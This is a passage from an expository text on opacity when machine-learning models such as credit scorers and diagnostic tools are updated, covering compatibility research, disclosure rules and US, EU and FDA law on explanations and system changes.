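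A borrower with an income of £30,000 and debts of £15,000 has the values (1, 0.5) and scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40. The lender would normally refuse, but this borrower is one of the few low scorers it approves at random. The borrower defaults, so the target is 0 and the score was 0.40 too high.

With squared error (halved, to keep the slope simple), the gradient rule changes each weight by the learning rate times the error times the feature. At a learning rate of 0.5, the new weights are:

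income: 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.40 × 1 = 0.4

debt: −0.4 − 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.5 = −0.5

The next applicant also earns £30,000 but owes only £6,000, so her values are (1, 0.2). A day earlier she would have scored 0.6 − 0.08 = 0.52 and got the loan. With the same values she now scores 0.4 − 0.10 = 0.30, and the lender refuses her. Nobody on £30,000 can now get a loan, since even a person with no debts would score only 0.40.

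A learning rate of 0.5 is far too high for real use. At 0.01, the same default would lower her score only from 0.52 to about 0.516, but five such defaults in a row would still take her below the cut-off.

This update is easy to explain because the model has only two weights. The income weight fell by 0.2 and the debt weight by 0.1, so 0.20 of the 0.22 she lost came from income and 0.02 from debt. An engineer could tell her that, and could add that another borrower's default caused the change. In the lender's neural network, one step can change 5,569 parameters, and subtracting the old values from the new ones gives 5,569 differences that nobody can interpret.

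### Same input, different output

Hatherley introduced the term "update opacity" for cases where experts cannot say why a new version of a model gives a different output from the old one for the same input. Hatherley treats it as a kind of inference opacity that concerns the relation between two versions instead of a single version's output.

Suppose a doctor enters a patient's symptoms and history into a diagnostic system and gets a diagnosis. Some months later, after an update, the system gives a different diagnosis for another patient who is the same in every relevant respect. The doctor might also get the two diagnoses on the same day at two hospitals that use the same product, if each hospital has updated its copy on its own patients' records. Sites that all receive an identical update from the provider don't have this second problem.

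A doctor can't simply believe the newer version of a system. Hatherley cites research showing that extra training data sometimes lowers a model's overall accuracy, or its accuracy for the group it already served worst. The doctor also can't question the system about the change, as they could a human colleague who had changed his mind.

In their later paper, Ferrario and Hatherley define update opacity more broadly, as a failure to keep important changes accessible to the people who rely on a system. The record of a change may be missing, buried in technical documents, or on screen in front of a clinician who has no time to read it. They also include changes outside the model, such as a new cut-off or a redesigned interface. This broader definition is more useful to a hospital manager, but much of what it covers isn't tool opacity, because better records and clearer writing would solve the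 problem. An expert with every record and plenty of time would still have difficulty comparing two inscrutable models.

### A better model and a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known experiment on whether updates harm the people who use a system. The researchers hired people online to play a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. Players could accept Marvin's label or give up any earnings on that object to have the right answer computed. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

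Marvin was right about 80 per cent of the time at first, so a player who always accepted its answers would break even on average. To make money, players had to work out where Marvin went wrong. Its mistakes followed a pattern, such as getting every blue square wrong, and players saw the result after each decision. The correct labels were random, so players could not become experts at the task itself and could only learn when to trust Marvin.

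Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 per cent after 75 of the game's 150 rounds. For one group of players, the pattern of mistakes stayed the same. For another, the new mistakes all fell within the old pattern, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. For the remaining group, Marvin made mistakes on objects it used to get right.

Players whose update introduced no new mistakes did better than before. Those who faced new kinds of mistakes did worse than they would have with no update, even though Marvin had become more accurate. Their results recovered as they learned the new pattern of mistakes.

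A better adviser can cost a player so much because of how the payments work. Suppose a player knows that Marvin fails on blue squares, which make up a fifth of the objects, and accepts its labels for everything else. She earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. After the update, Marvin is right about all the blue squares but wrong about 15 per cent of objects, none of them blue squares. If she doesn't change her habits, she accepts 65 good labels and 15 bad ones for every 100 objects. She gains 260 cents and loses 240, so she earns only 0.2 cents per object.

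This is the worst case, and the game exaggerates the harm by penalizing mistakes so heavily. But it also understates the harm, because players learned the truth within seconds, which let them recover. The credit union's loan officer finds out about a bad loan months later, and if the credit union updates its model every month, she may never catch up with the changes.

### Measuring how compatible an update is

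Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

C = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right)

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one on 88, but the new one gets 8 of the original 80 wrong.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
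| Old model right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The score is 72/80 = 0.90, but a user who hears only "90 per cent compatible" could easily get the wrong impression. Of the new model's 12 mistakes, 8 are on cases where users had good reason to trust the old one. The score also couldn't have been much lower. Two models that are right on 80 and 88 cases out of 100 must both be right on at least 68, so the lowest possible score is 68/80 = 0.85.

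The harm also depends on which applicants the 8 new mistakes affect. The mistakes may do little harm if they are all among self-employed applicants, whose files the loan officer checks anyway, but she will probably miss them if they are among people with salaried jobs. The score is 0.90 in both cases. Bansal and colleagues also define compatibility for an individual user, which only requires the new model to be right in cases where the old one was right and the user trusted it. To check this, a developer would have to know when each user trusted the old model.

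Bansal and colleagues tested how compatible ordinary updates are by training models on 200 cases, retraining them on 5,000, and averaging the results over 500 runs. Accuracy here is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Task | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | Weighted sum | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
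| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Reoffending | Weighted sum | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Death in hospital | Weighted sum | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every model improved, yet on credit risk about a third of the old correct answers became wrong. Going from 200 cases to 5,000 is a much bigger change than adding a month's loans, so routine retraining should cause less disruption. Readable models were also affected. A weighted sum had the lowest score in the table, though a developer could at least see which of its weights had changed.

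### Do people notice an update?

Players in Bansal's game found out about Marvin's new mistakes because they lost money. Without such feedback, people may not notice an update. Mohanty and colleagues asked 252 people to look for matches to portraits from the American Civil War, using Microsoft's 2017 and 2021 face recognition models. Each person did eight searches, each with one of the two models chosen at random, and after each search said whether the model had changed since the previous search.

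They were right 48.9 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They said the model had changed in 57 per cent of the cases where it had and 62 per cent of the cases where it hadn't. Yet the two models were very different. The old one returned an average of 378 results per search and found 54 per cent of the correct matches, while the new one returned an average of 20 and found 76 per cent.

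People rated the new model as more accurate without knowing which one they were using, but the new model helped them only a little. In searches that returned at least one correct match, they found 63 per cent of the correct matches with the new model and 56 per cent with the old. They were equally likely to pick a wrong face with either model.

These participants had only just started using both models, and nearly every search came with a new photograph, so they had little chance to learn what either model normally did. The credit union's loan officer has a year's experience and might do better, but experience can also mislead her. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that people who have seen an AI do well may carry high expectations into later tasks, even quite different ones. According to *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that users often keep trusting a system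 after an update makes it worse.

People can know that a system has been updated without understanding what changed. Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten regular users of the photograph website for two weeks. These users knew that a new model was available, but nobody told them how it differed. Seven preferred it overall. Their explanations of the difference contradicted one another. Some said the new model matched facial features better, while others said the old one did. One thought the new model could read writing on the photographs. Another found the old model slower, although both took the same time.

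### Explanations that compare versions

Most post-hoc explanations describe one version of a model. Hatherley concludes that these explanations can't reduce update opacity, and suggests developing ones that answer questions about two actual cases, such as why the system diagnosed this patient differently from a similar patient diagnosed in March.

Hatherley may be too pessimistic about existing methods, because an engineer who has both versions can run the same method on each and compare the results. This comparison was exact for the two-weight model, but for a neural network it can be much less reliable than either explanation alone. Suppose each explanation estimates the effect of income to within half a percentage point, and the estimates are 2.0 points for the old version and 2.4 for the new. The true effect might have risen by as much as 1.4 points or fallen by as much as 0.6, so the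 engineer can't tell whether it rose or fell.

The engineer also needs the old version, which may no longer exist. The hardware tool in *Look Before You Launch* saves each night's model as a file that nobody can alter, but keeps the file only for a limited time. After that, nobody can use it to reproduce that model's results. A customer of a hosted language model may never have had a copy of the model.

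### Update reports and compatible updates

A provider can also describe each update in general terms. Hatherley imagines update cards that list changes in a model's accuracy, training data, known weaknesses and biases. A card could have shown the loan officer that the new version was better at assessing self-employed applicants and worse at assessing people who had just changed jobs, which was what she most needed to know. It wouldn't have shown her why the system now recommended refusing a particular applicant. Hatherley doubts that anyone could maintain such cards for a system that changes every other day, let alone every ten minutes, and warns that the extra reading could overload busy users.

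Bansal and colleagues would rather prevent the disruption. They change what training minimises:

new loss = L + λ × (L on cases the old model got right)

L is the ordinary loss, and λ sets how much compatibility matters. If λ is 1, a mistake on a case that the old model got right counts double. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but high compatibility reduced accuracy much more. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one, but this preserves the old model's mistakes.

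*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user to improve the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy, and reports that the benefit varied widely between users. Personalised updates would suit two loan officers with different habits, but could bring back variation between sites. Two identical applicants might get different recommendations because different officers handled their files.

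Compatibility has other limits. Developers can only measure it where they know the right answers, and Hatherley points out that doctors have no agreed test for sepsis. Similarly, a lender doesn't know which of the people it refused would have repaid. If the world has changed, some answers that used to be correct *should* change, and a strong penalty for changing them would hold the model back when it needs updating. Compatible updates also leave the model inscrutable, so they make surprises rarer but don't explain the ones that still occur.

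Hatherley thinks readable models may often be the best option in high-stakes work, because users can see what an update has changed. This works only if a readable model is accurate enough for the job, as it often is with data like credit records.

### Which changes should users hear about?

If a provider announces every change, users will stop reading the announcements. If it announces none, they will rely on habits that no longer fit. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule for choosing. The provider first decides which properties of the system matter, such as accuracy overall and for particular groups, and measures them at deployment (t₀) and after each update (tᵢ). It then applies this test:

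if Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε, tell users about the update

Here m is the list of measurements, Δ measures how far apart two lists are, and ε is a threshold. The rule applies to updates that leave the system good enough to stay in use without a new legal assessment. Bigger changes call for stronger action than a notice.

The simplest version of Δ adds up the absolute differences. Suppose an update raises a lender's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.91, lowers its approval rate for people under 25 from 0.60 to 0.53, and raises it for the self-employed from 0.55 to 0.59. Then Δ is 0.01 + 0.07 + 0.04 = 0.12. With a threshold of 0.10, the lender would tell its loan officers about the update, even though accuracy has improved.

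Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the idea with an imaginary system that helps emergency doctors decide where to treat stroke patients. After new software on the hospitals' scanners alters the images, the provider retrains the model. Its overall accuracy rises slightly, but it now recommends transferring some elderly patients more often. They suggest a one-line banner saying that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, with a short summary one click away and a full record for auditors. Without such a notice, a doctor might treat a patient four days after the update without knowing that the system had changed, while the provider and the hospital could show that they had followed their procedures.

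The banner is a sensible design, and more likely to reach a busy doctor than a document in a repository. But the rule would produce it only if the provider measured transfer rates by age. In the earlier example, a lender that measured only accuracy would find a difference of 0.01 and disclose nothing. Ferrario and Hatherley acknowledge that no single method determines the right measurements or threshold, and leave the choice to be justified case by case.

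The rule also compares each version with the one at deployment, not with the one users last worked with. Suppose one update raises the approval rate for under-25s from 0.60 to 0.69, and the next lowers it to 0.51. Both rates are within 0.10 of the original, so neither update triggers a notice, even though the loan officer has just seen the rate drop by 0.18. And once a system has drifted past the threshold, every later update triggers a notice even if it changes almost nothing. Comparing each version with the last one users heard about would stop the needless notices, but it would still miss the drop of 0.18, because the lender announced neither update. To catch that drop, the lender would also need to compare each version with the one just before it.

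Nobody has yet shown that such notices improve decisions, and Ferrario and Hatherley leave that question to future work. Even a well-timed notice mostly tells users what has changed. That may be enough for the loan officer to adjust her habits, but an applicant who wants to know why she would have got the loan last month needs an explanation of the change.

### Advice that expires

The people a system makes decisions about can also lose explanations they could act on. Lenders and engineers often explain a refusal by saying what would have reversed it, such as a higher income. That explanation describes only the version of the model that made the decision, so an applicant who takes it as a promise and raises their income might still be refused by a later version.

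The two-weight model shows how quickly such advice can fail. Before the default, an applicant earning £27,000 with debts of £6,000 scored 0.46. The lender refused her and said, correctly, that an income of £29,000 would have been enough. She found a job paying £29,000 and applied again, but the weights had changed by then. She scored 0.29, lower than the first time, and would now need an income of £45,000.

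*Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) describes earlier research by Ferrario and Loi, who call it an "unfortunate counterfactual event" when a model update invalidates a lender's advice before the person who received it can benefit.

De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* that advice can also expire when the model stays the same. Acting on advice takes time, and the person's circumstances change in the meantime. Suppose a lender's fixed rule requires £1,000 a month left over after rent. An applicant has £900, so the lender advises her to earn another £100 a month. She does, but her rent goes up by £150, so she has only £850 left.

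For a linear model, De Toni and colleagues give a limit on how much a score can change between the advice and the new application. It depends on how far the model's weights move and how far the person's own details move. If her details stay as they were, the limit comes down to:

change in score ≤ k√d × (distance between old and new weights)

Here d is the number of features, and k is the largest size that any weight or feature can have. In the two-weight example, the weights moved by √(0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.22. For the applicant with values (1, 0.2), k can be 1, so her score could have changed by at most 1 × √2 × 0.22, or about 0.32. It fell by 0.22. A lender that knew how much its weights usually moved in a year could use this bound to estimate how long its advice would stay valid.

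An obvious precaution is to add a safety margin, for instance by advising an extra £4,000 of income where £2,000 would do. De Toni and colleagues prove that no fixed margin is always enough, because a strong enough trend will eventually overtake it. In their simulations, advice with a built-in margin failed more often as the trend grew stronger. A margin also means that some people will work towards a target they never needed to reach.

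Their own method forecasts how a person's circumstances are likely to develop and bases its advice on that forecast. In their tests, this advice held up better than advice that ignored time. But the method needs a good forecast and assumes that the model stays fixed. Asking for fresh advice later doesn't solve the problem. In their example, a woman called Alice spends years getting a degree because a lender advised it. If she then learns that she also needs a 10 per cent rise in income, the requirements may have changed again by the time she gets it.

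A lender could put an expiry date on its advice and, until then, use the old version of the model for people who had acted on it. That would be fair to the applicant who raised her income to £29,000. But the lender would also make some loans that the newer model rates as too risky. If the newer model is right because living costs have gone up, she might get a loan she can't afford to repay.

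## What does the law require when a decision is hard to explain?

The applicant who scored 9.1 per cent may have a legal right to an explanation, however complex the lender's network is. American credit law has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s. EU law gives people a right to information about automated decisions, and will add duties for many AI systems from December 2027. Most of these legal requirements deal with inscrutability. They offer much less to someone who can read a system's decision rule but can't see the sense in it. The requirements on updates mostly concern providers and regulators, not the people who use the systems.

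### What an American lender has to tell her

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a US lender that refuses a credit application to send the applicant an adverse action notice. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days from the completed application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't just write that she fell short of its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. According to the regulation's official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

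The lender has to give its actual reasons, so it must work back from the score to the features behind it. The commentary describes two methods for a points-based scorecard. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each feature with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The features on which she falls furthest behind are the reasons. Suppose applicants need 100 points and she has 75:

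| Feature | Her points | Average, people who just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debt | 15 | 31 | 28 |
| Missed payments | 10 | 24 | 30 |
| Length of employment | 20 | 22 | 27 |
| Income | 30 | 27 | 33 |
| Total | 75 | 104 | 118 |

She loses the most points on debt (16) when compared with people who just passed, but on missed payments (20) when compared with all applicants. A lender that gave two reasons would name the same two either way, but in a different order, and she might reasonably take the first as the problem to fix.

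A neural network doesn't assign points to each feature, so the lender has to estimate each feature's contribution. It can do this with a method such as SHAP, perhaps using people who barely passed as the baseline. The commentary accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes, but a network has no points to check the results against. Krishna and colleagues also found that explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. A lender could therefore follow a respectable procedure and still leave the feature that mattered most out of its explanation.

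In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator responsible for Regulation B, addressed lenders that use complex algorithms in any part of a credit decision. These lenders must still provide the notice the regulation requires, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary of the circular in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*. In a footnote, the CFPB added that lenders relying on post-hoc explanations must be able to check that these approximations are accurate, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. On a strict reading, lenders could not use some neural networks at all.

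The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons. However, the CFPB's warning that complexity is no excuse is no longer official guidance. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains how lawyers can keep using the withdrawn documents in lawsuits. That seems reasonable for this circular, because its main point follows from the regulation itself, but judges don't have to adopt the CFPB's earlier interpretation.

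### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In most cases, she can also give her own view, contest the decision and insist that a human review it. Lawyers argued for years over whether these rights included a right to an explanation of an individual decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided that they did.

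A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to disclose anything further. It had so far disclosed little more than her score and the fact that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

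An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this wasn't enough. But the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done its duty, even though the agency had disclosed nothing more. CK challenged that decision too, and the new court asked an expert what the agency should provide. The expert listed CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK had good reason to check, because the information the agency had sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

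The CJEU ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so the agency couldn't satisfy the law by sending her a complex formula or a description of every step. The explanation must also let her see which of her personal data the agency used. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

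That is a counterfactual explanation. It suits an opaque model because a lender can check it by running the network. A LIME surrogate is harder to defend because the ruling requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and a surrogate only approximates that procedure.

The Court didn't discuss surrogates, and the case may not have involved tool opacity. The expert could ask for a formula and a list of ranges, so the model was probably an ordinary scorecard. A future court will have to decide how much a company must explain when its own engineers can't follow the model, and whether one counterfactual is enough when a dozen others were available.

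The Court was clearer about secrecy. A company can't refuse to explain a decision just because it thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret. It has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person gets to see. An Austrian law that normally denied access in such cases was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. This is a sensible way to deal with a secret formula, which a judge can read on CK's behalf. It wouldn't help much with a neural network, because the judge would understand its 5,569 parameters no better than the engineer does.

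### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets extra rules for high-risk systems. Annex III lists the main high-risk uses, which include credit assessment, employment and education (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Under Article 13, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, any functions that help explain its output. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that it is doing so. None of these duties requires an interpretable model, and the Act doesn't define "interpret", so a provider could argue that a ranking of features is enough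 for a bank to interpret a score.

The European Commission's text of *Article 86* also gives people a right to an explanation. Somebody who thinks a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers only decisions that are based on the output of an Annex III system and have legal or similarly significant effects, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

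BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, takes this to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply where a person can get an explanation under the GDPR (*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making*, BEUC (2026)). If so, the new right matters most when a human makes the decision with a system's help, as the credit union's loan officer does. BEUC wants the CJEU's standard to apply in these cases too. It also wants explanations detailed enough for people to spot breaches of the Act, such as biased training data or a lack of human oversight. That would make complaints much more effective, but it reads a lot into the phrase "main elements of the decision". A small credit union also may not know about flaws in its supplier's training data.

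As of December 2026, most of these duties don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 86 wasn't postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, so Article 86 probably covers no systems until those rules take effect.

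The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before their deadline, until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that installs a network in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under the AI Act. Its applicants would have to rely on the GDPR.

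### A lawful notice about tinned pineapple

Suppose an American lender uses the scorecard that adds risk points for buying tinned pineapple. It refuses an application and sends this notice:

> We are unable to approve your application for a personal loan. The principal reasons for our decision are:
>
> 1. Purchase of tinned pineapple in the past month
> 2. Number of missed payments

Once a lender has given the specific, real reasons for its decision, Regulation B's commentary doesn't require it to explain how or why a feature counted against the applicant. The lender must disclose a reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, and the commentary gives the age of a car as an example. The drafters had therefore considered non-intuitive rules and chosen to require only disclosure.

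In a 2023 circular, the CFPB later told lenders that use shopping data to give more detail than a phrase like "purchasing history", and suggested naming, for instance, the type of goods. It has withdrawn this circular too (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). But even the most specific wording would only name a purchase, such as tinned pineapple, without explaining why it affected the decision.

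The notice is of some use to the applicant. If she never buys pineapple, she can tell the lender that her flatmate used her loyalty card. If she does buy it, she can stop, which might get her the loan without making her any more likely to repay it. But with only the notice, she can't judge whether the rule is fair. Someone with the lender's data could test whether buying pineapple is a proxy for neighbourhood.

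She would be only slightly better off in the EU. The lender could largely meet the CJEU's standard by telling her that it would have approved her without the pineapple. The ruling requires companies to explain how they used a person's data, but not why the pattern they relied on should hold. If she contests the decision, a member of staff will review it without understanding the pattern any better than she does. She would learn more from the lender's records of why it kept the rule, but the ruling doesn't give her a right to see them.

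### Officials have to justify their criteria

A private lender can mostly choose its own criteria, as long as it doesn't discriminate unlawfully. Public officials have less freedom. An American court can strike down a federal agency's rule as arbitrary if the agency hasn't explained how the evidence supports it. For many rules, the agency also has to publish a draft, invite comments and answer the important ones. Since the *Chenery* cases of the 1940s, courts have judged an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted, not by better ones its lawyers thought of later. A post-hoc explanation that an agency produces only after somebody sues would fit badly with this principle.

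Strandburg compares choosing the criteria for a decision tool to making a rule of this kind. Officials who have to explain a criterion in public may notice that it is mistaken, and will find it harder to hide a bad motive. Outsiders can also correct them. Suppose a benefits agency looks for fraud by flagging anyone who has changed their phone number twice in a year. If the agency has to defend this criterion publicly, a charity can point out that people often change their numbers when they leave a violent partner. The charity can't raise this objection if the criterion is hidden inside a neural network.

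Strandburg still thinks such an agency can explain much about the tool's design and use, and that the greatest loss is in unusual cases. People who don't know the criteria can't easily foresee where those criteria will go wrong, and the agency's fraud experts can't tell the data scientists what they have missed.

Eden Sarid and Omri Ben-Zvi make a more fundamental objection in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*. They argue that officials respect people's agency by giving them adequate reasons, and that an inscrutable tool undermines this. On this view, a government body can wrong someone even when its decision is correct. They also worry that if officials and citizens get used to accepting results nobody can explain, government could come to depend on something closer to faith than reason.

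Their argument is about inscrutability, but it seems to apply just as well to a readable rule that makes no sense. The benefits agency could publish its phone-number rule and still have no answer for a woman who asked what her phone had to do with fraud.

An American court might not demand an explanation. Judges often defer to agencies on technical predictions, and they might accept careful tests showing that the rule finds fraud as sufficient evidence. Human officials don't always give their real reasons either. But when an official gives a bad reason, the person affected can argue with it and a court can reject it. Both have much less to evaluate when the decision rests on a correlation that has passed its tests but has no known explanation.

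### When does an update make a new system?

The AI Act treats systems that change over time roughly as product law treats a rebuilt machine. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. For credit scoring and most other Annex III uses, the provider does this check itself. The European Commission's text of *Article 43* requires the provider to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification".

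Under Article 3(23), a change to a system already in use is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed it. For systems that keep learning, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation.

A credit-score supplier could use this exemption by writing down that it will retrain its model every month on new loan outcomes, keep accuracy above 89 per cent, and keep the gap between groups' error rates under two percentage points. Any version within those limits would then need no new assessment, even if it refused hundreds of people the previous version would have approved.

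It is uncertain how the test works in less clear-cut cases. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper in a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. If the retailer starts using it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. The retailer would then legally become the provider and have to assess the system itself.

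Other changes in the example are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the tool on the last twelve months of applications, which could shift results between demographic groups. It might adjust the weights or lower the shortlist cut-off, using settings the supplier provided. The supplier might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Schnurr thinks much depends on what the original assessment covered, which gives providers a reason to define its scope broadly. In June 2026 the Commission was still working on guidelines.

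The test also works poorly for systems that depend on one another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one tool estimates the risk of an operation and another uses that estimate to determine when to raise an alarm on the ward. The supplier of the risk tool recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. The scores now mean something slightly different from those the alarm tool was tested on by its own supplier, so the alarm tool may get worse even though nobody has changed it. Neither supplier has necessarily made a substantial modification.

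### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again for each one (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

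A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a company whose software looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it whenever hospitals buy a new type of scanner. The plan could require each new version to find at least 92 per cent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans, with the detection rate falling by no more than one percentage point for any age group. A version that failed would not be released. If the company wanted the software to look for tumours as well, it would normally have to submit a new application.

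This is stricter than the AI Act's approach to credit scoring, because the regulator examines the limits before the device goes on sale. But an update can stay within limits on overall performance and still change the device in ways that matter to users. If the old version found 93 of 100 strokes and the new one finds a different 93, the update passes. A doctor who had learned which strokes the old version tended to miss would now check the wrong scans, like the players in Bansal's game after Marvin's update.

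### Updates that nobody has to announce

Under both schemes, the size or type of a change determines whether someone must reassess the system, but not whether users hear about it. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the instructions to list changes the provider has determined in advance, so the credit union's loan officer could look up that her system is retrained monthly. The Act doesn't require the supplier to tell her when a new version arrives or how it differs. If the update makes the accuracy figures in the instructions wrong, the supplier should correct them, but she would only find out by rereading the instructions.

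American device law leaves a similar gap. The FDA can require a manufacturer to notify users when a device doesn't work as intended under its plan, but that wouldn't cover an update that goes as planned. The FDA's nonbinding guidance recommends that the labelling mention the plan and describe changes as the manufacturer makes them.

A tool can therefore be retrained without any warning to users at the time, if the retraining was planned or doesn't affect compliance. Users may also get no warning of a new cut-off if the original assessment allowed for it. Any of these changes could alter the recommendations the loan officer gets on the next file she opens. The threshold that Ferrario and Hatherley propose would catch some of them, but no law has adopted it.

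Neither Regulation B nor the AI Act requires a lender to tell a rejected applicant that its model has since changed, or that its advice to raise her income is out of date. She can apply again and get new reasons, but these will cover only the new decision.

The CJEU came closest to requiring a comparison when it held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why the profile behind CK's refusal differed from the favourable result it had sent her. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the two results came from different versions of a model. Still, an applicant who scored 7.9 per cent in March and 8.1 per cent in April, with the same details, could try the same argument, and the lender might then have to explain a difference that its engineers don't know how to explain.

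## Is opacity a reason to reject a reliable system?

The law can require an explanation that a lender's engineers don't know how to give. The lender might argue that its network's opacity shouldn't count against it if the network makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers did and the officers couldn't fully explain their decisions either.

### The double-standard argument

Zerilli and three co-authors made the best-known version of this argument in 2019. The year before, a House of Lords committee had said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on people's lives unless it could produce a full explanation of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues supported a right to an explanation, but thought that demands like this held machines to a standard no human meets. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces their argument to two premises: opaque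 AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if they are, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from them.

The first premise is more plausible than it sounds, because people's explanations are usually brief. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, notes that a hiring committee might call a candidate's references unconvincing, and that such reports never describe the members' brains. An engineer can give a similar reason for a network's decision by finding a change to the application that would have reversed it.

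The reasons people give may also be untrue. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people photos of two faces and asked which they found more attractive, then sometimes secretly gave them the photo they had rejected. Many people didn't notice and explained why they had chosen it.

Professionals can be wrong about their reasons too. Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, studied how English magistrates decide whether to release defendants on bail. A simple rule that based each decision on a single fact predicted their decisions better than models that weighed several facts together. Some magistrates relied on facts not included in the law on bail, but magistrates did not report these facts as influential. All the magistrates were highly confident in their decisions.

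Other experiments suggest that people often know their reasons quite well. For *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies with 1,144 Americans. In three, people made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. These reported weights correlated with weights estimated separately from the choices, on average at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. In the other two studies, observers saw all of a person's choices and could earn money for accuracy, but identified the weights less accurately than the person had. So people weren't just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

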